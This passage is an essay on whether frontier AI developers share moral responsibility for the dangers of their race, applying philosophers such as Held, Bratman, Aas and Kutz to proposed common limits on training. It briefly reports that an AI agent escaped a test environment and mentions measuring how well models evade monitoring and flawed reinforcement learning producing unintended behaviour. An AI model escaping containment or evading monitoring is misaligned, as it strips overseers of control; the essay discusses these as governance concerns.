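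No catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can blame the developers for one. At most, they are to blame for leaving the danger higher than it need be. For now, Held's argument is more useful as a case for a forward-looking duty to organise. Tracy Isaacs, discussed next, has a similar idea of "putative groups", which would have to become collectives to solve a problem.

Rivalry makes the duty harder to fulfil. Passengers who organise give nothing away, but developers may have to reveal information that helps their competitors. The evaluation group METR met this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate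 other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because a rival that sped up would add to the danger, but a company protecting its lead would give the same one.

The biggest difference is that the passengers are bystanders, while the developers create the danger themselves. This strengthens the case against the developers in one respect, because someone who helped put a stranger at risk has no good reason to ask, as a bystander might, why he should be the one to rescue him.

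In another respect, Held's argument is less necessary for developers than for passengers. A passenger cannot stop the assault by keeping his own hands still, but a developer can end its own contribution to the danger by stopping work, so we can criticise it for its own recklessness without a theory of group omissions. Held's argument adds something only where no developer can remove the danger alone, as with the pressure in the five-developer example, which the companies could relieve only by slowing down together.

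Joseph Metz has tried to explain how a group can be responsible for this kind of omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it hard to see what someone contributes to a group's failure if she could have made no difference on her own. He looks instead at what the group was able to do, as with people who could have prevented global warming together but did nothing. The Encyclopedia cautions that ability is only one condition of responsibility. Ability alone would not satisfy Petersson, who also asks whether the members had considered what they could do as a group.

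### How far the developers have organised

By late 2026 at least two developers had considered it in some detail. Before that, their main common institution was the Frontier Model Forum, through which members exchange some safety information. In a technical report on testing models, the Forum describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological weapons. This gives companies a common way to describe dangerous capabilities, but a framework that one company writes for itself does not commit the others to stop at any point.

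In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits". They would commit not to build models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He wanted to base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

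Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, though he admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that concern.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

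In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the two men argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Labs that have not settled these points are still some way from being an organised group in Held's sense.

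Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, in which reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out tasks by rewarding its successes.

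*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

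Kaplan had two other objections, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

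Kaplan would also have developers track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would verify the results. Anthropic has already said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several organisations. But the third measure could be awkward, because Anthropic held back much of the evidence when METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up AI research.

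The argument between the two companies resembles the one over whether to lift the girder on "three" or "ten". Both companies want a common limit on the pace of development, but they disagree about what should trigger it. On Petersson's test, they have now thought about what developers could do as a group, so they could be to blame as a group if they let the matter drop. It would be unfair to blame them yet, because Kaplan answered within about two weeks and a careful reply to a technical proposal takes time.

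The comparison also makes the problem look too easy. Any count will do for lifting a girder, but a bad measure might make AI more dangerous, as Kaplan fears. A poorly chosen measure could also treat the companies unequally. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model reads a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. The two models predict the word equally well, but the second appears much closer to the limit.

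Even so, an imperfect limit might be better than continued argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple rule against training models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that the rule would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and agree that companies could game it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best ones. If this holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could also include the ones Kaplan wants.

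Held's duty to organise requires OpenAI and Anthropic to find a way of choosing a measure even if they disagree about which is best. They could let an outside panel choose, for instance, or accept a temporary limit while the technical work continues. They would also need the other developers to join, since a limit on two companies would leave the rest free to overtake them. Any developer that refused even to discuss a limit would be like the person who would not think about lifting the girder, and would be individually to blame for not seeking cooperation.

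OpenAI and Anthropic have a better claim to be like Schmid's passenger, who tried to rally the others. Both have published information that could help a rival, and both have accepted some delay. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. If the other developers turned them down, it would be wrong to blame OpenAI and Anthropic for the failure to organise. But unlike the passenger, who had no part in the assault, they are still building the models that create the danger, and calling for a limit does not excuse the risks they take in the meantime.

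## Do rivals in a race share a goal?

Held's strangers share only the emergency in front of them. The developers may share more, since they are all trying to build much the same thing. If that gives them a shared goal, they could count as a group that acts and can be blamed for what it does. The evidence suggests they do not share the goal of racing, though a few may be starting to share the smaller goal of setting rules for the race.

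### Isaacs's two levels of responsibility

Tracy Isaacs thinks two kinds of group can act. According to King's review of her 2011 book, *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts*, one is the organisation, a corporate agent such as a company or university. The other is the goal-oriented collective, which has no formal structure. It forms when people act together toward a shared goal, like a couple taking a walk or a stadium crowd doing the wave. Each member must share the goal and intentionally do a part, which may be as small as standing up and raising her arms at the right moment.

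Isaacs argues that groups of both kinds can be responsible, because some morally important acts can only be done by a group. Suppose a charity run raises two million dollars for cancer research. No single runner raised that money, so the praise belongs to the runners as a group. Isaacs adds that we misjudge individuals if we ignore what the group did. A runner who brought in $200 also helped to raise two million. A man who kills during a genocide commits a murder and also takes part in destroying a people, and we cannot fully judge the killing without considering the genocide.

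However, the group's guilt does not pass automatically to its members. When a collective is guilty of genocide, each participant is guilty of his own contribution to it. Isaacs denies that this lets participants escape blame, because each contribution takes on some of the moral character of the collective act.

The developers would be a goal-oriented collective only if they shared a goal. If they were one, the group would be responsible for the danger of the race, and each developer, such as Google, would be responsible for what it added. But we would judge a rushed safety test at Google more harshly than if the company had been careless on its own, because the test would be Google's part in something the developers were doing together.

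### Bratman's test

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies action and planning, gave an influential account of shared goals in his 1993 paper *Shared Intention*. Suppose two neighbours paint a house. Put simply, they share an intention to paint it if they meet three conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them paint the house. It is not enough that each intends to do some painting.
- Each intends that they do it because both of them intend it, and by means of plans that fit together.
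- Both of them know all this, and each knows that the other knows.

The neighbours can share an intention without agreeing on every detail. But they do not share an intention if one wants red all over, the other wants blue all over, and neither will compromise. Nor does a man share an intention with his friend if he plans to get them both to New York by locking the friend in the boot of his car.

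The developers do not seem to meet the first condition. OpenAI intends to build the most capable AI itself, and each of its rivals intends the same for itself. These goals are parallel, like those of two shoppers running for the last loaf of bread, who both want it but don't intend to get it together.

Rivals can share a goal. Each runner in an organised race wants to win, but she also wants the race to take place. She waits for the starting gun, keeps to the course, and would be disappointed if nobody else turned up. The runners all know this about one another, so they can share the goal of holding a race even though only one can win it.

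Much of what insiders say suggests that a developer would be relieved rather than sorry if its rivals withdrew. They describe the competition as a pressure they would like to escape, and people who enter a race for its own sake don't describe it that way.

OpenAI views competition more favourably in its November statement on keeping people in control. It argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes this has a reason to want rivals. But a baker may think a town is better off with two bakeries without intending that he and the other baker compete together, or trying to make his plans fit with hers.

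In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). One would end the race by force, with a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A firm that did this would be more like the man who uses his car boot than a fellow runner.

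The developers therefore do not share the goal of racing under Bratman's test, but Christopher Kutz's test of participation is easier to meet.

### Signs of a common project

The best evidence that a developer once saw the race as a common project is OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI that benefited everyone.

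A company that meant this would have a goal that a rival could achieve for it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a company would have an enmity of 0 towards careful rivals. If every team had an enmity of 0 towards the others, none would gain by cutting its safety level.

Even so, one company's promise does not create a shared intention, because the other developers would need matching intentions and all of them would have to know it. OpenAI also kept the right to judge which projects were careful enough, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise would help least in a close race, where the pressure is probably greatest. OpenAI offered to give way only to a project that was about to get there first, so two companies that were equally close could each keep waiting for the other to pull ahead.

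It is also uncertain whether the promise still holds. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared several versions of the company's corporate restructuring. According to its *November update*, the commitment lapses by default under one version and survives with the rest of the Charter under another.

Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of how OpenAI works published in April, left out the company's earlier commitment to step aside. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals here's what's changing* (2026) took the omission to mean that the company would no longer do so.

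In the new statement, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This improves on the Charter because it could apply in a close race, but it is much vaguer, with no trigger and no promise to give way to anyone. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not explain what happened to the old commitment. Rivals therefore have little reason to rely on the new statement, which matters because Bratman's third condition depends on what each party can know about the others' intentions.

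More recent evidence points to a narrower shared goal. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on the American regulator through which brokers and investment firms police themselves. A few days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting methods to make "better collective action" possible.

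The three companies might meet Bratman's conditions here. Each would have to intend that they set up the body together, and know that the others intended it too. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity would not rule this out. Two neighbours can share an intention to paint a house before they have chosen a colour, provided each is willing to settle on one. But a company can explore an idea without intending to carry it out, and it might join such talks mainly to keep the rules from hurting it.

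Coming to share this goal would not make the developers jointly guilty of creating the danger. Drivers who campaign together for a speed limit are not collectively guilty of speeding, though they could be collectively to blame for abandoning the campaign. So Isaacs's account of goal-oriented collectives does not support blaming the developers collectively for the race itself.

### The family in the water

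Isaacs also considers problems that only a group could solve when no such group exists yet. King illustrates this with an example similar to one of Isaacs's. A boat has capsized, a family is struggling in the water, and it would take at least four onlookers to rescue them. Isaacs would call the people who ought to carry out the rescue a putative group with a putative obligation to do it.

A common limit on AI development is like the rescue in that no developer can create one alone. The developers who could create it together would be the putative group. Each would have to help turn that group into a real one and then do its part in creating the limit.

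King objects that no collective exists yet to have the obligation. It forms only when people start the rescue, so we cannot say beforehand who belongs to it. If twelve people are on the shore and any four could rescue the family, which four have the duty? King accepts that each onlooker may have a duty to help form a group, but that is an individual duty, and we could believe in it without any theory of collectives.

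He has a similar worry about blame. The collective that did the wave existed only while people were doing it, so it makes no sense to ask what it did afterwards. Once the members of a goal-oriented collective give up their goal, there may be no group left to blame. This matters less for developers than for a crowd, because if the talks about a standards body collapse, the companies will still exist, and each can answer for its part in the failure.

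Isaacs has a partial defence. On Aas's reading in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), she holds that an unorganised group only ever has something like the beginnings of an obligation. This avoids a duty that belongs to nobody, but it leaves unclear why anyone on the shore has to act on those beginnings now.

In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe rejects the assumption behind King's objection. He thinks that a loose group, such as the people who share an office, can have an obligation without being an agent, and that the group's obligation often explains its members' obligations. This fits how people talk when they say "we ought to do something". King could reply that people who say this often mean only that each of them should help.

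### "I will if you will"

Unlike King, Aas thinks that people who are ready to act together are already organised enough for the group to have a real obligation.

Aas begins by asking what a group's obligation requires of its members. A tow-truck driver has no duty to hitch up a car if the company's owner has provided nowhere to take it. But if nobody at the company cares about the job, or even checks whether the others would do their part, they cannot all be excused by one another's laziness. Aas takes this point from Robert Goodin.

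They owe a kind of readiness to act together. Aas imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who can remove him only by killing him together and cannot safely discuss it. No guard has a duty to strike first, because a failed attempt would be disastrous for him. He only has to be willing to join in if the others do, but a guard who would hang back fails in this duty even if the chance never comes.

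Aas tentatively concludes that a group has an obligation to do something if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- Its members have a duty to be prepared to do their part once they are sufficiently sure that enough others will do theirs.
- If they were all prepared in this way, the group would be likely enough to succeed.

Like Petersson's test, these conditions require no formal organisation. When strangers on a beach search for a way to reach a drowning swimmer, we say they are trying to save him. None of them is trying to save him alone, since each knows this is impossible. Aas infers that the group itself is trying, and he regards anything that can succeed by trying as an agent.

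He also applies his view to the great powers that failed to stop Germany before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1939. At first he thinks they probably had an obligation to act together, but he later allows that some may have been unable to do their part because of domestic political troubles. If so, their inaction was very bad but did not breach an obligation to act together.

A developer might have the same excuse for refusing a long slowdown, because its investors might not accept one and a company that loses its funding cannot do its part. But OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November suggest that a developer can slow down at least briefly, and on Aas's view being unwilling is no excuse.

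In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This statement has almost exactly the form Aas asks for. But if two companies each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep their promises and go on racing forever. Goodin noticed this problem, and Aas accepts that readiness may have to be more complicated than "I will if you will". One practical solution would be an agreement that takes effect on a fixed date once every company has signed it.

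Readiness can also require people to remove whatever stops them from trusting one another. Aas discusses the German officers who might have killed Hitler but did not dare reveal themselves to one another. If their code of honour kept them from the deception needed to evade the secret police, they may have had a duty to give up that code. Developers have a simpler problem, which is that none can easily tell whether another has slowed down. A company that offers to slow down if others verifiably do so, but will not let anyone verify its own conduct, is not ready in Aas's sense.

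### Duties that belong to each company

Stephanie Collins answers King by giving the first duties to individuals. In a case of hers that Aas discusses, people on a beach can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Collins says each person must first take steps toward forming a group that can coordinate its members. The group has a duty to save the swimmer only once it exists. The developers already exist, so it is clear who has the first duty.

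Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group with no way of making decisions has no obligations, because the purpose of an obligation is to guide a decision. She denies that matching promises amount to a group decision. For example, if a driver decides to turn left if the car in front does, both drivers' decisions cause her to turn, but the two of them have not decided anything as a group.

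Collins's conclusion is limited to large groups such as humanity. If a giant loudspeaker ordered everyone to halt climate change, no single listener could decide to do it. She allows that joint obligations are more plausible for two people. Half a dozen developers are much closer in number to two people than to humanity, and each can make decisions in response to a demand that they agree on a limit, so her argument doesn't rule out Aas's view of the developers.

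Aas objects that if everyone on the beach is lazy, nobody could achieve anything by trying to organise the rest, so it is hard to see why anyone should have to try. But a person can offer to help without anyone else's cooperation, and offering takes almost no effort. She will also rarely know that the others are unwilling until she has asked. Similarly, a developer can publish the terms on which it would accept a limit, and it would give up far less by doing so than by slowing down alone.

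Some philosophers are more sceptical than Collins and deny that even a small unorganised group can have an obligation. They object that "they ought to act" does not tell any particular member what to do. Good intentions may be enough for the passengers in Held's subway car to stop the attacker, but they will not settle the details of a limit on AI. The sceptics therefore think people should concentrate on building a body that can decide.

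If the developers never organise and a disaster follows, a sceptic can blame each company for not taking the steps it should have taken, but cannot say that the companies failed as a group to prevent the disaster. This drawback of the sceptics' view seems tolerable, because an unorganised group could not apologise or pay compensation anyway.

All these cases involve people on beaches and riverbanks, but Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) argue in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations* that companies have the same duties. A firm's members can design its decision procedures to take account of moral reasons. One objection is that an organisation should do only what its founders set it up to do. Peter Singer takes this view of an art gallery that might give its money to the poor. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that group agents can have the same kinds of obligation as people, and that these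 are no weaker. A developer could not refuse to help just because its founders set it up to build AI.

Aas and Collins disagree about who has the obligation, but they would ask nearly the same of each developer. It should say on what terms it would accept a limit, respond to others' proposals, allow outside checks, and keep to the limit once enough others do. Neither would require a developer to slow down alone.

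But these arguments do not show that developers owe more than general beneficence requires. A duty based only on the ability to help would apply equally to a chip maker or a government that could help bring about a limit. If developers have a stricter duty, it must come from what they have done to create the danger.

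## Is each developer complicit in what its rivals do?

Complicity is involvement in a wrong that somebody else commits, or that several people commit together. A getaway driver, for example, is responsible for the robbery even though he never enters the bank. If developers are complicit in one another's conduct, each is responsible for accidents with its rivals' models as well as its own. That could support a stricter duty than beneficence does.

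Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives the best-known philosophical account of complicity. His original principle probably does not cover developers in the AI race, but other philosophers have revised it in ways that would.

### Two common-sense principles

Kutz starts from two principles that most people grow up with. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, sets them out roughly as follows:

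- A person is accountable for a harm only if something he did made a difference to whether it happened. Kutz calls this the Individual Difference Principle.
- A person is accountable for a harm only if he could control whether it happened, by producing or preventing it. This is the Control Principle.

Being accountable here means owing others some response to the harm, such as an apology or compensation.

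The two principles work well for a boy who breaks a window, but badly for many harms that people do together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, imagines three people who each stab a victim once. Any two of the wounds would kill him, but one alone would not. The three have plainly killed him together, yet each can truthfully say that his own blow was not enough to kill and that the victim would have died without it.

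In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2000) uses "the disappearance of individual accountability" to name the problem that if no individual makes a difference, no individual is accountable, and since groups consist only of individuals, nobody is accountable for what groups do.

Kutz sees some use for the two principles. In reply to a critical review by John Gardner, Levine points out that Kutz still holds people specially accountable for harm they cause directly. Complicity adds further accountability for those who take part in what a group does.

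### What counts as taking part

Kutz's Complicity Principle has two parts. The basis is what makes a person accountable, and the object is what he is accountable for.

- **Basis:** A person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally takes part in their wrong, or in the harm they cause.
- **Object:** He is accountable for everything they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

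Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, repeats an example Kutz uses to separate what a person is accountable for from the basis of that accountability. If a man tells his little brother to hit somebody, the man is accountable for his brother's blow because he gave the order. Kutz thinks the basis must always be a fact about the person held accountable, since it would be unfair to hold people to account simply for what others have done.

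In a group, the relevant fact is a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something the group does together. Suppose two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. The first is the exclusive author of the cheese purchase because only she can say "I did it", but both are inclusive authors of the picnic because each can say "we did it". Exclusive authorship depends on what a person causes, while inclusive authorship depends on the goal that explains her action, so she can be an inclusive author even if her own contribution has no effect.

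Kutz's test is less demanding than Bratman's, because the friends don't have to adjust their plans to each other. Their goals only have to overlap, meaning that at least one outcome would satisfy them both. According to Lawson, Kutz made the test undemanding on purpose, to include employees who protest that they were only doing their job and members of criminal gangs that keep each person ignorant of what the others do.

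People can also take part without wanting the result. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the mines and certainly does not want anyone to step on one. Kutz still holds him accountable, though less so than the vice-president who has to promote the mines. So to escape the Complicity Principle, developers would have to show that they are not doing anything together, not just that none of them wants its rivals' models to be unsafe.

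### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen set off a firestorm that suffocated many civilians in their shelters. Levine, who heard Kutz discuss the case, puts civilian deaths at 35,000, while historians cited by Hormio estimate about 25,000. By Levine's account, 999 planes would have killed exactly as many people as 1,000. Kutz describes each crewman's contribution as "marginal to the point of insignificance".

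The Individual Difference Principle would excuse every crewman on the raid, because the same number of people would have died if he had stayed home. The Control Principle would excuse him too, because he could neither have destroyed the city nor saved it. Both principles would also excuse most of the thousands of others who helped plan and support the raid.

Under the Complicity Principle, each crewman is accountable for the destruction of the whole city, rather than one eight-thousandth of it, because he intended to do his part in the raid. Kutz found support for the principle in what the men said afterwards. Some were indifferent, some thought the raid a necessary evil, and some regretted it, but they all judged themselves by what they had done together rather than by the difference each had made.

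Kutz accepts the objection that every bomb made some difference, since the fires would have spread in a slightly different pattern without it. But he thinks this difference has no moral importance, because the deaths and suffering would have been just as great. A survivor also wouldn't care much which plane had dropped which bomb.

Levine would not accuse any individual crewman of homicide. He thinks the men owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Somebody who spent the war at home in Iowa owed none of this. Hormio similarly argues that complicity does not always deserve blame.

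Tracy Isaacs and Margaret Gilbert worry that the principle treats everyone alike. As Lawson reports, Gilbert thinks a strong reading would let us blame any one bomber for destroying the city, which seems absurd. Kutz partly answers this worry in a later chapter, *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000). He argues that a participatory intention meets only a "threshold condition", which makes a person accountable in some form. The person's role and relation to the victims then determine what he owes.

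A developer cannot use the crewman's excuse that he was one of thousands, because there are only a handful of developers. In the example of five developers, when one company left, the total risk fell partly because its rivals hurried less. If the real race is anything like this, then under the Individual Difference Principle, each developer is already accountable for some of the danger from its rivals' models.

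The Complicity Principle would still greatly change the developer's position. In the same example, the developer would have to answer for the whole 9.6% risk, not just the 2.8 percentage points that its departure would remove. People harmed by a rival's model could also demand a response from the developer without first proving that it had made that accident more likely.

### Harms that nobody plans

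Many serious harms happen without anyone planning them. Kutz, in *Problematic Accountability*, calls these "unstructured collective harms", and his chief example is environmental damage from many small sources. Like a crewman in the Dresden bombing, a single polluter makes no significant difference. But the crewman intended to do his part in a raid, while a woman driving to work doesn't intend to do her part in warming the planet. Without this participatory intention, the usual basis for the Complicity Principle is missing.

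Kutz still thinks polluters have something to answer for. He thinks people feel some pressure to see themselves as members of the group that does the harm, but that the links between individual and group, in a phrase Hormio quotes, "dissolve under reflection". A driver who looks for something that she and the other drivers are trying to do together will not find it. Kutz also believes that a theory of accountability must be able to motivate real people, so he looks for other reasons that could lead them to stop contributing.

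Hormio argues that consumers can be complicit in climate change, building on the idea of a quasi-participatory intention, which is a looser connection than the one between the crewman and the raid. Francis defends a related idea, quasi-participatory accountability, which holds that people can be accountable for the results of a group's behaviour if they identify with that behaviour and see themselves as taking part in collective action. This basis is weaker because it depends so heavily on how people see themselves. A driver who has never thought of her commute as part of a collective action would not be accountable, although her car emits as much as anyone else's.

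Levine raises a case that is closer to the AI race. Everyone drives too fast on the Washington Beltway, and at least one person dies there each day. A driver doing 70 miles an hour makes the road no more dangerous than it would be without him, and if he alone slowed down, it would become slightly more dangerous. Levine asks whether such a driver is complicit in the deaths but does not answer. Anthropic described its own position in similar terms when it warned that slowing down alone might leave everyone less safe. (Whether the conduct of others excuses a developer is a separate question, since a person can be complicit and still have an excuse.)

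### Three readings of the race

Developers intend to compete, but they do not intend their rivals' models to be unsafe. Whether intending to compete is enough to make them complicit depends on what kind of activity the race is.

If the race is read as a joint enterprise, the developers are like the crews that bombed Dresden. For that to hold, their goals would have to overlap, but each developer wants to be first, and no outcome would satisfy them all.

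Each developer might see itself as contributing to a broader shared goal, such as bringing powerful AI into the world, whoever builds it, or keeping the United States ahead of China. Kutz suggests a way to tell whether such a goal is real. Someone who wears a dark suit to fit in at IBM would wear jeans if he worked at Apple, because what he wears depends on what the group expects. Similarly, a developer that was really doing its part in a national effort would change its conduct when the effort required it, perhaps by handing a discovery to an American competitor that could use it sooner.

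OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival would have passed this test, but the joint-enterprise reading needs evidence that several developers, not just one, act for a common goal even when it means losing their own lead.

If that evidence appeared, the developers would find it hard to deny complicity. On Hormio's interpretation of Kutz, people who take part in a joint activity are also accountable for its unintended results if they could have foreseen them. Several of the developers have warned of a catastrophe, so they could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Tort law has a similar doctrine, concert of action, which can make people who pursue a common plan liable for one another's acts.

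**The race as an unplanned harm.** On this account, each developer pursues only its own success, and the danger results from their separate decisions. This account assumes much less, and it fits what insiders describe.

Developers are still more closely connected than polluters, because a developer may well speed up when a rival does, whereas a commuter does not drive further when her neighbour buys a car. According to Hormio, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela counts even a teenage fashion as a weak form of collective action, because the girls in a town who wear miniskirts share a reason, which is to do as the others do. Developers who hurry because the others are hurrying have a similar reason, although they want to win rather than to be alike.

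Developers also know they are in a race and talk about it constantly. They meet half of Francis's description, because they see their own work as part of a larger pattern. They do not seem to meet the other half, which is identifying with that pattern, because people do not usually identify with a pressure they want to escape.

On the third reading, developers are **not complicit at all**, because competing with someone is not a way of taking part in what he does. If a baker opens an hour earlier and the baker across the road stops cleaning his ovens to keep up, the dirty ovens are the second baker's fault. This applies to AI only if a developer can take proper care whatever its rivals do, and if their pressure on it is no worse than ordinary competition. The first condition is plausible for a company as rich as Google. The second is harder to accept, because AI developers, unlike bakers,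 have said that their competition might end in a catastrophe.

The second reading seems the most accurate. If so, Kutz's own principle does not make OpenAI complicit in what Google does, and the case for complicity depends on changing the principle.

### Knowing instead of intending

Lawson thinks Kutz was wrong to define collective action before asking who is accountable for it. He would begin with the wrongs that need explaining, including climate change. Under his modified principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome that results from everyone's contributions, even if she shares no goal with anyone. Lawson argues that her accountability depends on how she ought to understand her actions, not on how she happens to think of them.

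This change would cover the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described how competition raises the danger, so they cannot claim to be contributing to it unknowingly. Lawson considered also including people who should know they are contributing but don't. He held back because it is hard to say how much people must find out about the remote effects of their actions. That problem hardly arises for companies that employ experts to study the risks.

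A drawback of Lawson's principle here is that it applies to harmful outcomes, and no catastrophe has happened. We could treat the raised risk as a harm in itself, as we might when someone leaves a loaded gun in a playground and nobody touches it, but Lawson does not make that argument.

The principle also covers many people. Chip makers, investors, and customers who have read the warnings and still pay for a subscription all knowingly contribute to the race, so each would be accountable for the whole outcome.

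Lawson tries to soften this result by recognising degrees of responsibility. He suggests that a person is more responsible the more her role forces her to treat the group's harmful goal as worth pursuing for its own sake. This works for the land-mine company, where the vice-president must care about selling mines and the shipping clerk need only care about parcels. It works badly for side effects, the cases Lawson added to Kutz's principle. Motorists do not treat a warmer planet as worth pursuing, and developers do not treat a rival's carelessness that way either.

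### Does an accomplice have to make a difference?

Petersson, who used the example of the trapped man and the girder, thinks that Kutz and Lawson both weaken the causal requirement for responsibility too much. In his view, people share responsibility for an event only if they were causally involved in it.

Petersson argues that Dresden does not show otherwise. Even if the city would have burned without a particular crew, it would not have burned at exactly the same moment or in the same way. The crew was therefore involved in causing the fire, although it did not affect whether there was one. He treats this involvement as necessary for shared responsibility but not sufficient. How much blame a crew member deserves also depends on factors like what he knew and intended.

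Petersson supports the requirement with an example from a television comedy. A blind young neo-Nazi joins a march, unaware that his mother has replaced the swastikas on his clothes with harmless symbols. The march stirs up some violence, but the sight of him reduces it. He intends to take part, so Kutz's principle would seem to make him accountable for the violence. Petersson would blame him for trying, but not for violence that he reduced. This seems right, and it shows that intending to take part is not enough to make someone accountable for what a group does.

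Causation can also identify those responsible when nothing else connects them. Petersson mentions the fishermen whose separate catches emptied the cod grounds off Newfoundland. The crews had no common plan, and the stock would probably have collapsed even with one trawler fewer. We can find out who might be responsible only by tracing the collapse back to the crews that helped cause it.

We can trace an AI accident in the same way. Suppose Google planned eight weeks of safety tests for a model, cut them to three when OpenAI announced a competing product, and missed a fault that later caused a disaster. OpenAI's announcement would be part of the explanation, so OpenAI could share responsibility under Petersson's requirement. But if the disaster came from a Google engineer's mistake that eight weeks of tests would not have caught, the announcement would not be part of the explanation, and the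 requirement would rule OpenAI out.

The requirement makes accusations harder to prove, since outsiders rarely know why a company shortened its tests. But it would be unfair to blame OpenAI merely because its announcement had an effect. The company might have tested its own product thoroughly and not known that Google would cut corners in response.

Brölde, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, propose an account of complicity for harms that involve no coordination or shared intention to cause them. They keep a causal condition but broaden it to include production. An act produces an outcome, in the usual sense of the term, if it is part of the process that actually brings the outcome about, even if something else would have done so anyway. They add conditions of voluntariness and foreseeability. They also draw on the idea of moral taint, that a person's connection with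 a wrong can stain him even if he did not commit it.

Production fits some links between developers better than others. If one company publishes a dangerous method and another builds it into a model, the first has supplied part of what caused the harm. Competitive pressure is less direct, because it gives the rival a reason to hurry and the rival decides whether to do so. Still, we often hold people partly responsible for what they give others reason to do. A manager who sets delivery times that drivers can meet only by speeding shares the blame for a crash, although each driver chose to speed.

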